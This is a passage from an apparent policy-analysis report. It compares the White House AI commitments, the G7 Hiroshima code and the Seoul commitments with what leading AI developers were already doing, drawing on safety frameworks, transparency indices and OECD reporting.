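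This exclusion was in place well before the White House text. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported on the day of the launch that the bounty did not cover problems with the models themselves. According to the rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that runs the programme, safety problems are excluded because they are not usually separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly, and dealing with them often takes substantial research. The only exception is a safety problem that also has a verifiable effect on security.

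If the word "or" in the commitment is read literally, OpenAI already met it, because its bounty programme included its AI systems. But the first half of the sentence suggests that the drafters wanted people to be paid for finding unsafe behaviour, and OpenAI's rules excluded such payments. On this stricter reading, the commitment asked for something that few if any signatories were doing.

The literal reading seems more likely to prevail if a company ever has to defend itself. Under that reading, companies could choose an older practice instead of the new one named in the text. OpenAI eventually paid for safety reports under a public programme, but that programme launched on 25 March 2026, more than two and a half years after the signing (OpenAI, 2026).

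### Labels for generated images and sound

The fifth commitment commits companies to developing a way to mark AI-generated images and audio, using a watermark or provenance data (information attached to a file about where it came from). Companies must also develop tools that let people check whether content came from the company's own system. The mark must identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

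The wording of the watermarking pledge suggests that at least some of the seven companies did not yet have a working watermark. The commitment covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark. A company that released an image generator in January and finished its watermark in June would never have to add the mark to that generator's output. The text also sets no deadline for developing the watermark. The drafters would hardly have needed these terms if every company already had one.

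This supports the view in The Batch that labelling was the exception in an otherwise easy list. But it cannot show how many companies had a watermark or a detection tool by July 2023, so the demand could belong in either the "some" or the "none" class. The commitment also has large gaps, since it does not cover text, content that people can readily tell from reality, or the default voices of AI assistants. Ee and O'Brien note that marking text is technically difficult, but they could not tell whether that was why the companies left it out.

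### Promises that no conduct would clearly break

The seventh commitment is to prioritise research on societal risks. Under its detailed terms, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. The eighth commitment is to support research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education and training for students and workers.

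Almost any large developer could point to something that fits. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, for example, describes giving selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale. A breach is much harder to think of, since even a company that halved its trust and safety team could claim to have empowered the remaining staff. These two commitments belong in the fourth class, as does the promise in the first commitment to advance research on safety and interpretability (the study of how models reach their answers).

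A commitment's heading is a poor guide to how much it requires. The heading of the second commitment says only that companies will "work toward" sharing information, but the details require each company to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. The third commitment's heading uses the equally soft phrase "invest in", but its details specify who may have access to the model weights.

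The table sorts the main demands. "Not known" means that the public evidence discussed above does not settle the matter for that company.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Class on 21 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably all |
| Outside testers | Yes | Yes, ARC | Yes, vendors and contractors | At least some |
| Attention to weapons risks | Yes | Yes, but disclosed after signing | Yes | At least some |
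| Attention to self-replication | Yes, on early versions | Probably | No test described | Some |
| Published results of adversarial tests | Yes | Not known in detail | Yes, with little on weapons | At least some |
| Insider-threat detection | Not known | Not known | Not known | Definite, but no public baseline |
| AI systems included in a bug bounty | Yes | Not known | Not known | At least some |
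| Bounty for unsafe model behaviour | Excluded from its programme | Not known | Not known | Few or none |
| Tool to identify the company's own generated images and audio | Not known | Not known | Not known | Some or none |
| Forum for frontier safety standards | Launched five days later | Launched five days later | Not a founder | None, unless an older body counts |
| Research on societal risks, help with great challenges | – | – | – | Too vague to test |

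Meta's position on self-replication is the best evidence in the table against the strict version of the "lowest common denominator" claim. If Meta had neither tested for self-replication nor given it any attention, the commitments went beyond what the least advanced signatory was doing, but only for some future models.

### The scope clause

The July text's restriction to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" affects five of the eight commitments: those on red-teaming, security, bounties, labels and public reports. Its examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

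These five contain nearly all the definite demands. The other three commitments applied from signing day, but two of them, on societal risks and great challenges, are vague. The forum was therefore the only definite new requirement that did not depend on a more powerful model, and it had no deadline. The White House nonetheless said the companies were making the commitments "immediately".

The clause is also unclear because nobody defined "overall more powerful". A new model might be better than GPT-4 at programming and worse at everything else. The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it means July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, every later model that beats GPT-4 is within scope. If it means the time of each new release, a company always one step behind the leader would never have a model within scope.

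The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September 2023 text for the second group of signatories, compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced, whereas the July text compares it with the best on the market. Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some overall measure of ability, and a company's own best model scores 60. If the company releases models that score 75, 90 and 105 over the next two years, the July text covers only the last of these, while the September text covers all three.

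The two texts have the same effect on a company whose own model already scores 100. The change therefore mattered only for companies behind the frontier, and it mattered a great deal for them because their next improvement would bring the duties into force. That suits a pledge meant to bring laggards up to the level of leaders.

However, some of the companies that most needed the change had signed the earlier version. The July list of frontier models includes no models from Meta, Microsoft or Inflection. Unless the original seven also accepted the new wording, Meta could have released a model better than Llama 2 but weaker than GPT-4 without triggering the commitments that apply only to models within the scope. Those commitments would have applied to Cohere and IBM, which signed in September, if they released a model better than their own best.

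The September text covered more models but gave companies more room to decide what to do about each one. Companies had to attend to the five kinds of risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company with a modest model for business documents could reasonably decide that self-replication was irrelevant. The text also stated that different companies have different responsibilities, and it made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws and contractual obligations.

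Neither version covers a model that is weaker overall but dangerous in one respect. If a company built a small model specialising in biology, and its general abilities fell below the threshold, the first commitment would not require the company to red-team it, even for biological weapons risks.

### Was the Frontier Model Forum already planned?

The Frontier Model Forum, which four of the seven companies launched five days after signing, is one of the few places to look for an effect of the commitments. According to Ee and O'Brien, its aims included identifying best practices and enabling independent, standardised evaluations of models, which is close to the second commitment.

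Amazon, Meta and Inflection made the same promise as the Forum's four founders but did not take part. This counts a little against the idea that the pledge alone led to the Forum, and suggests that the founders had reasons of their own. The evidence is not strong, because the text allows a company to join any "forum or mechanism", and the other three could have been looking for an alternative. Ee and O'Brien thought the three companies might still share information in a more limited way.

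The wording of the commitment fits both explanations. A drafter might have written "establish or join" after hearing that four companies were about to establish a forum and three were not, or with no particular body in mind. The text gives an existing government document, the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as an example of the standards that such a forum could adopt.

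Membership of an existing body might also have been enough. Ee and O'Brien mention the Partnership on AI, an older organisation of companies and other groups. A signatory that belonged to it could have claimed to be in a suitable forum already, although the commitment specifies standards for frontier AI safety, a narrower subject than AI in general.

Dated records of the Forum's planning would help show whether the White House talks led to its creation. Even if the four companies had agreed to create it before the talks began, the talks could have affected its timing or aims. If the idea first came up during the talks, the companies might still have created the Forum to influence legislation, and accepted the commitments for the same reason.

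### The White House accord of September 2026

The same classes apply, more tentatively, to the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Every large developer has internal controls of some kind. Unless the accord specifies which ones, the internal controls requirement is either codification or too vague to test.

The promise of outside auditors could require more. ARC tested what GPT-4 could do, but an auditor would normally check whether a company follows its own rules, and a company with plenty of experience of outside testing may have never had such an audit. How much more the promise requires depends largely on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the findings. Board oversight would be a real change for a company whose directors rarely discuss safety, but not for one that already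 has a board safety committee. In each case, the right baseline is what the signatories were doing in late September 2026, because their practices had changed over the previous three years.

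## The Hiroshima code of conduct compared with practice in October 2023

Eight of the eleven actions in the G7's code of 30 October 2023 closely match the eight White House commitments, sometimes in almost the same words. Both texts say, for example, that the mark on AI-generated content need not identify the user. Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments in July, said the code built on them and would put them into practice globally.

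Because the code has no list of signatories, the best available baseline is what the leading developers were doing in October 2023. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) says that the companies that later made the Seoul commitments had not explicitly endorsed the code. This overlooks Inflection's blog post, but it suggests that public endorsements were rare.

### What the code added to the White House commitments

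The table matches each action with its nearest White House counterpart and sorts the additions into the four classes.

| Action in the code | White House counterpart | Main additions | Class of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and reduce risks throughout development | Red-teaming | Tests at several stages, traceable data and decisions | At least some |
| 2. Deal with weaknesses and misuse after release | Bounties | Monitoring for incidents and misuse | Some |
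| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limits | Public reports | Risks to human rights, updates to earlier reports | No clear baseline |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Information sharing | Incident reports, including to public authorities | Few or none, if read strictly |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None | The whole action | All six companies reviewed, if read loosely |
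| 6. Secure systems and model weights | Security | Physical security, regular reviews | At least some |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Labels for images and audio | Text where feasible, notices that a user is dealing with AI | Some or none |
| 8. Prioritise research on risks | Research on societal risks | A longer list of subjects | Too vague to test |
| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | Great challenges | Support for the UN's development goals | Too vague to test |
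| 10. Advance international technical standards | None | The whole action | Too vague to test |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, manage training data | None | The whole action | Too vague to test, apart from obeying the law |

Where the code repeats a White House commitment, it often asks for less than companies had already promised in July. Those companies had agreed to give "significant attention" to risks such as cyberattacks and self-replication, while the code asks organisations to "devote attention" to a longer list of risks "as appropriate". The companies had also promised some form of bounty scheme, whereas the G7 only encouraged organisations to consider one.

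The code has a wider scope than the White House commitments, most of whose definite demands applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. The code does not exempt existing models and covers advanced systems both before and after release, so GPT-4 would have been within scope from the start. This may be the code's largest addition for the July signatories. But the G7 did not define "the most advanced AI systems", so a company behind the frontier could argue that its models did not count.

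The seventh action also combines wider scope with softer terms. It extends marking from images and audio to all content, which would include text, but only "where appropriate and technically feasible". Since text is difficult to mark, a company could leave it unmarked and say that marking it was not yet feasible.

Of the three actions with no direct counterpart, the fifth is the most definite. It says organisations should develop, implement and disclose policies for managing risk across a system's whole life, update them regularly and train staff in them. The tenth only encourages organisations to contribute to technical standards and to use them where appropriate, and a company could satisfy it by sending one engineer to a standards committee. The eleventh encourages "appropriate measures" to manage data quality and "appropriate safeguards" for privacy and copyright. It uses "should" only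 for complying with the law, which organisations already had to do.

Before the eleven actions, the code also states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The White House text contains no such prohibition. The prohibition would be the most demanding sentence in the code if the G7 had explained which risks are substantial or who decides, but as written, each company can conclude that its own systems pose no such risk.

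This vagueness is partly deliberate, since the G7 wanted the code to work in countries with different laws. Habuka and Socol de la Osa find that the code builds on and closely aligns with policies the G7 members already had. So the drafters codified government policy as well as company promises. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* describes the code as high-level principles rather than specific requirements.

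### The safety policies published before Bletchley

A few days before the G7 adopted the code, the British government produced unusually good evidence of what the leading companies said they were doing. Its Technology Secretary had asked developers to set out their safety policies ahead of the international AI safety summit it was about to host at Bletchley Park. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the same day.

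Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices on the government's list. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might have met and none for one it did not meet, and at least two people checked each score. Anthropic received 82% of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

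These scores measure how well the companies' documents matched the list, which is not quite the same as how carefully the companies behaved. Anthropic lost points on training data because it apparently misread the question as one about users' data. Amazon sent a short reply and lost points for things it did not mention. A careless company could have scored well by describing procedures that its staff ignored. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues call their work a rapid review.

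Three days before the code appeared, all six companies had published some account of how they managed risk, because the British government had asked them to. On a loose reading, they therefore already met much of the code's fifth action. A baseline taken a week before the code might have shown less compliance, and a researcher who did not know about the British request could easily have credited the G7 with the new documents.

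On a stricter reading, only Anthropic met the fifth action, because only it had published a policy on what it would do as its models became more capable. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. But the code, unlike the later Seoul commitments, does not require a policy to specify in advance which capabilities would trigger which precautions, so the looser reading is closer to the text.

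Incident reporting looks more like a real addition. None of the six did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, and the fourth action says that organisations should share information with those authorities, "as appropriate", on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. However, the action's heading only calls for organisations to "work towards" this, and the code does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A company that told one government about one serious failure could probably claim to be working towards it.

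Practice on the second action varied. Meta lost points on preventing and monitoring misuse, largely because anyone can download its models and run them where Meta can't monitor them. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later tested whether outsiders could report problems to AI companies by sending test reports and reviewing the companies' procedures as of February 2024. Google and Nvidia received perfect scores, but most companies did so badly that listing an email address and answering messages would have put a company in the top five.

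Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also identified practices on the British list that none of the six companies followed. One was inviting outsiders to assess a model's input data and sharing information from audits of that data. Another was preparing for worst-case misuse, including by being able to withdraw a model quickly. The G7 code requires neither practice. It encourages "appropriate measures" on data and calls for "appropriate action" on misuse.

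The British list from the same week called for more, which is fairly strong evidence that the Hiroshima code could have done so too. It does not show that companies would have agreed to more, because the British list was also guidance and nobody had signed it.

All six companies followed the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. The eighth action in the G7 code is also too broad.

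### How much companies disclosed in October 2023

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers that month on what they told the public about their main foundation models. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many uses. Eight of the ten developers had signed the White House commitments by then. The index used 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The researchers used only public information and let the companies dispute their scores before publication, which eight of the ten did.

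The average score was 37 out of 100. Companies were fairly open about their models' capabilities, averaging 62% of the available points, but much less open about risks (24%), measures to reduce those risks (26%) and training data (20%). No company scored any points on the copyright and licence status of its data or on measures to deal with copyright. None offered an assessment of its safeguards that came from a third party or that outsiders could reproduce.

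These results are most relevant to the third action, on public reports. On 30 October most developers were some way from publishing the full account of risks that it describes, though Meta and OpenAI each scored 57% on risks while Inflection and Amazon scored zero. The index is weaker evidence about the eleventh action, because a company that discloses nothing about copyright may still have safeguards for it, and the G7 did not require companies to disclose them.

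Meta came first in the index, with 54 points, and last in the review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Companies that release their model weights tend to publish more about how they built the model, which earned Meta points for transparency. Meta lost points for the same releases on the British list, which covers the security of weights and the prevention of misuse. Anthropic led on the British list but scored zero on training data in the index. The code covers transparency as well as security and misuse, so the "lowest common denominator" among companies depends on the subject.

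### Why later changes in disclosure say little about the code

The researchers repeated the index in 2024 and 2025, and the average went up and then down again.

| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
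| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 index recorded a jump in disclosure within seven months of the code's publication, but the researchers had also changed their method. In 2023 they looked for information that companies had already published, and in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report for publication. On average, companies used these reports to disclose new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index itself, together with other interventions, drove the improvement. That explanation is better supported than one based on the code, because the companies wrote the new disclosures in answer to the index's questions.

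The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These newcomers cannot explain all of the fall, because companies scored in both years also lost points. Meta lost 29, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, with smaller losses at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Harder questions could account for some of these losses, but a few companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

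Six developers appear in all three editions. Among them, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66, despite the disclosures it had dropped. Meta and OpenAI had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, while AI21 Labs did not sign the White House commitments and was not an original signatory of the Seoul ones. Six companies are far too few to show that signing made companies less open, but their scores don't support the idea that it made them more open.

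Researchers cannot compare companies that accepted the Hiroshima code with those that did not, because nobody knows which companies accepted it. Wan and colleagues could make that comparison for the European Union's code of practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI law. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but that may be because companies that already disclosed more were more willing to sign.

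The average fell in 2025, although the code's text had not changed since 2024 and the G7 had launched its reporting scheme that February. Anyone who credits the code with the earlier rise therefore needs another explanation for the fall. Companies also faced many other influences in those years, including new AI laws and copyright lawsuits, which may have discouraged them from discussing their training data.

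### What companies told the OECD

In March 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover risk assessment, security, public reports, governance and incidents, the marking of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

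The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from organisations in Japan, seven from the United States, and no more than two from any other country. The organisations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telephone companies, consultancies and three businesses with fewer than ten employees. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

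The OECD's own analysis was favourable. Its *How are AI developers managing risks?* presents preliminary findings from the first 20 reports. In the accompanying press release, OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to be more advanced. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* adds that every participant reported several layers of risk management. It found less consistency on training data, where some developers documented their models thoroughly and others said little.

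Answers to most of these questions do not show when a practice began. OpenAI had used outside testers since August 2022, long before the code existed, but a company that started in March 2025, a month before the first deadline, could describe its practice in the same words. OpenAI's answer would be evidence that the code codified existing practice, while the other company's might be evidence that the code or the questionnaire had an effect.

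Many of the answers did not establish that a practice existed. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations described their governance without clearly separating what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, which invited a general yes. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures showing how well these worked. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later rewrite without leaving any trace in its report.

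A company's admission that it lacks a safeguard is more useful here than a claim that it has one. If a company says in 2025 that it has no watermark, the code had not led it to adopt one in the previous year and a half, whatever the company was doing in 2023. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger firms were testing watermarks and similar tools but that adoption remained limited. Most organisations instead told users about AI through their policies or product design. The seventh action therefore asked for something that many organisations lacked, and most of those that reported had still not done it. Some of them, such as consultancies, may have had little content to mark.

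Neither the OECD's accounts of the first round nor Bogen and colleagues give an example of a safeguard or test that a company adopted because of the code or the questionnaire. An individual report may contain one. But Bogen and colleagues recommended encouraging companies to explain how their governance had changed, whether because of the framework or something else, and to distinguish measures in use from planned ones, which suggests that the reports did not already do this well.

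The OECD launched the second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. The OECD lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the organisations that promised to complete it, along with the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The next analysis will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

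This wider membership will make it harder to tell what the leading developers have changed. The new questions also weaken comparisons with 2025, because a practice may first appear in a company's 2026 report only because nobody had asked about it before. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that the second version still does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could complete it without naming any risk from its own systems.

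### The case that reporting was the new demand

Some of the code's defenders could still argue that it required something new, because it led companies to answer the same questions in public. Nobody had done that under the White House commitments, which had no common way of reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the OECD scheme as the first international framework for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI, so no company was taking part in it in October 2023.

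Public disclosure could matter even if companies changed nothing else. The British request before Bletchley led Google DeepMind and OpenAI to state publicly that they had not finished their policies for more capable models, which gave outsiders something to check later. The OECD's questionnaire evidently took enough effort to put some organisations off. According to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of the 17 that had joined the task force to help develop the questionnaire submitted a report.

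Reporting also seems to have changed how some companies worked internally. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. Many said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. This effect resembles the one Chayes and Chayes expected from treaty negotiations. The interviews are the best evidence that the Hiroshima process changed anything inside a company, but the evidence is weak because they covered only organisations that had chosen to take part, and clearer responsibilities do not necessarily lead to better safeguards.

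The argument that the code levelled up practice is weakest for the most important companies. Bogen and colleagues found that some leading developers relied heavily on documents they had already published, and that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones. For OpenAI or Anthropic, much of the exercise was pointing readers to existing material. Smaller firms that had never written down their procedures had more to do, so any levelling up probably happened among them.

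The G7's October 2023 code encouraged organisations to help develop monitoring, but the reporting questionnaire did not exist for another fifteen months, and a company could have followed all eleven actions without filling it in. The questionnaire's limited effects therefore come from the 2025 reporting scheme, not the code. That scheme also puts little pressure on organisations that report weak practices. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants objected strongly, arguing that rankings would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part.

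## The Seoul commitments compared with practice in May 2024

Unlike the G7's code, the Seoul commitments came with a list of signatories and a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. When the 16 companies signed on 21 May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had each already published one. Each Seoul commitment can be compared with these three frameworks, which set out what the leading companies had promised on their own.

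### The three existing frameworks

Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and each level has its own security and testing requirements. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would pause training if a model approached level 3 before the matching precautions were ready.

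OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, rates models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model gets one score without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would keep developing only those that scored high or below.

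Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May, four days before the pledge. The framework lists seven "critical capability levels", such as the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and describes tests that should give a warning before a model reaches one. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and said the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

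### Risk assessment and thresholds

On the day of the Seoul announcement, the AI safety researcher Stein-Perlman (2024) noted which companies already met each of the eight commitments in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. He worked from memory and public information and invited corrections, so his verdicts are only a useful first guess.

Commitment I is to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. All three frameworks are more specific, because they state how often to test in terms of effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a company would have needed to train the model if training methods had not improved. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase and OpenAI after every twofold increase, while Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

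Over a 16-fold increase in effective compute from one model to the next, Anthropic would run two rounds of these tests, OpenAI four and Google DeepMind one. The UK government's text sets no interval, so a company could test the finished model once, shortly before release.

The text also sets a weak standard for outside testing. Assessments "should also consider" results from independent evaluators and governments, again "as appropriate". Four major developers had agreed to more at the Bletchley summit six months earlier, where they said they would open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late-April Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Google had shared its Gemini model with the institute, but only with the safety training and filters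 switched on, according to Stein-Perlman. The Seoul text could have repeated the Bletchley promise and set a deadline, but it left outside testing to each company's judgement.

Commitment II is to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had anything similar, and the commitment went further than what they had written. Under it, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold.

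Anthropic came closest to a measurable threshold. It listed five sample tasks for judging whether a model could act dangerously on its own, such as writing a simple worm that would spread to undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. OpenAI gave a reason for each of its risk levels and added two example scenarios, but some of the levels are hard to test. For example, a model's persuasiveness is "high" when it matches that of "a country-wide change agent". Google DeepMind described each of its levels in a sentence and had not yet set the pass marks for its tests.

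### Safeguards and the promise to stop

Commitment III requires companies to "articulate" how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. Anthropic had specified safeguards for level 3 models. Before training one, it would need security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. It could release one only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

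Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards on release, but did not say which capabilities required which levels, planning to do so in a later version of its framework. A strict reading of commitment III would have required Google to finish that work. On a looser reading, the company's existing promise to draw up a response plan whenever a model triggered a warning was enough.

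Commitment IV contains the most demanding sentence in the text. If safeguards cannot keep a model's risks below the thresholds, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar promises, and Anthropic had also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Google DeepMind had been less firm. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. In an earlier post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman observed that the framework often uses the word "aim" and never uses "commit". By signing in Seoul, Google turned a tentative plan into a commitment within four days. This changed what the company had promised, but it does not show whether Google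 would have stopped without the commitment.

Read literally, commitment IV was stricter than Anthropic's policy too. Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The Seoul text has no such exception, but it allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. Anthropic could probably have relied on that provision.

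The Seoul text also required less than Anthropic required of itself. It leaves unclear whether "deploy" covers a company's own use of a model before release. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards applied to internal use, and included keeping records of that use for at least 30 days and monitoring them for abuse. Stein-Perlman regretted that the Seoul text did not address internal use, since much of the risk might come from companies using AI to develop more AI.

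### Governance, transparency and outsiders

Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to carry out the first four, and commitment VI is to adhere to all five and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for doing so. Stein-Perlman thought both "too meta to evaluate". That seems right about commitment V, but for commitment VI an outsider can at least check whether a company has said who is responsible. Anthropic had a designated officer who reported to the board every quarter. OpenAI had set up a Safety Advisory Group to make recommendations, but its leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify who decides.

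It is much harder to judge whether resources are "sufficient". Days before the summit, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded a team working on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, according to *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), an AFP report in The Star. If OpenAI had disbanded the team a week later, nobody could have said with confidence whether it had broken commitment VI.

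To meet Commitment VII, on public transparency, at least one of the three leading companies had to change its practice. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o and said its evaluation under its framework had found medium risk at most. But it had not published the tests, a report on the results or the "scorecard" of risk ratings, and Stein-Perlman concluded that it was clearly failing to meet this commitment. The framework contained only a sample scorecard with invented ratings. Google had published test results for its recent models but had not promised to do so again, and Anthropic had promised to publish results "where possible".

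The commitments let signatories withhold information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". OpenAI could have used this exception to withhold the details of a test on biological weapons, but probably not a table of four risk ratings.

Under Commitment VIII, signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. Stein-Perlman found that no company had explicitly explained this. That finding may be slightly too harsh on OpenAI, whose framework said that independent third parties would audit its risk evaluations, at intervals set by its advisory group or whenever its leadership or board asked. But OpenAI had not said whether any outsider would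 assess the framework itself. Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve independent parties.

| Commitment | Compared with the three frameworks | Class on 21 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Less specific, with no interval between tests | Some |
| II. Set thresholds | Similar, but with more explanation and clearer tests | Some |
| III. Explain safeguards | Similar, and more than Google had worked out | Some |
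| IV. Stop if risks stay too high | Similar to Anthropic and OpenAI, firmer than Google | Some |
| V. Keep investing | No definite demand | Too vague to test |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Similar to Anthropic and OpenAI on roles, more than Google had published | Some for roles, too vague on resources |
| VII. Be transparent | More than OpenAI was doing | Some at most |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | More than any of them had fully explained | Few or none |

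Commitments II, III, IV and VIII mostly require written statements that "set out" thresholds and processes, "articulate" safeguards and "explain" the role of outsiders. A company could do all of this in one document before running any tests. The requirements on a company's conduct are mainly in commitments I and VI, and in the promise in commitment IV to stop.

### The timing of Google DeepMind's framework

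Google DeepMind published its framework four days before Google signed the Seoul commitments. The pledge may have codified a framework that Google DeepMind would have published anyway. But if Google DeepMind wrote or hurried the framework because of the summit, the pledge had an effect before anyone signed it.

There is good evidence that the company had begun the work long before. In October 2023 it told the British government that it was preparing such a policy. Two months before the framework appeared, its safety team published a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, and Dragan and colleagues describe the framework as building on that research. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published their own policies by then, which would have put some pressure on Google to follow even without a summit.

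The document looks unfinished, though. It did not link the safeguards to the capability levels or name anyone as responsible for decisions. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, written before the summit, suggested that the company might have rushed the document out in time for Seoul, and relayed a secondhand claim that the safety team had better and more detailed plans. This is speculation and hearsay, but it fits the state of the document. The early 2025 target for full implementation also matches the Seoul deadline, which may be a coincidence.

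Most plausibly, Google DeepMind was already going to publish a framework in 2024 and chose the week because of the summit. In that case, the summit brought publication forward, perhaps by a few months, and may have made the first version less detailed than it would otherwise have been. The British government probably also deserves some credit for the framework, though more because of its request before Bletchley than because of the Seoul text.

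### Three signatories with a framework and thirteen without

On 21 May, three of the 16 signatories had a safety framework, up from two a week earlier. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* points out that Google DeepMind's framework applies to all of Google, so Google counts as one of the three.

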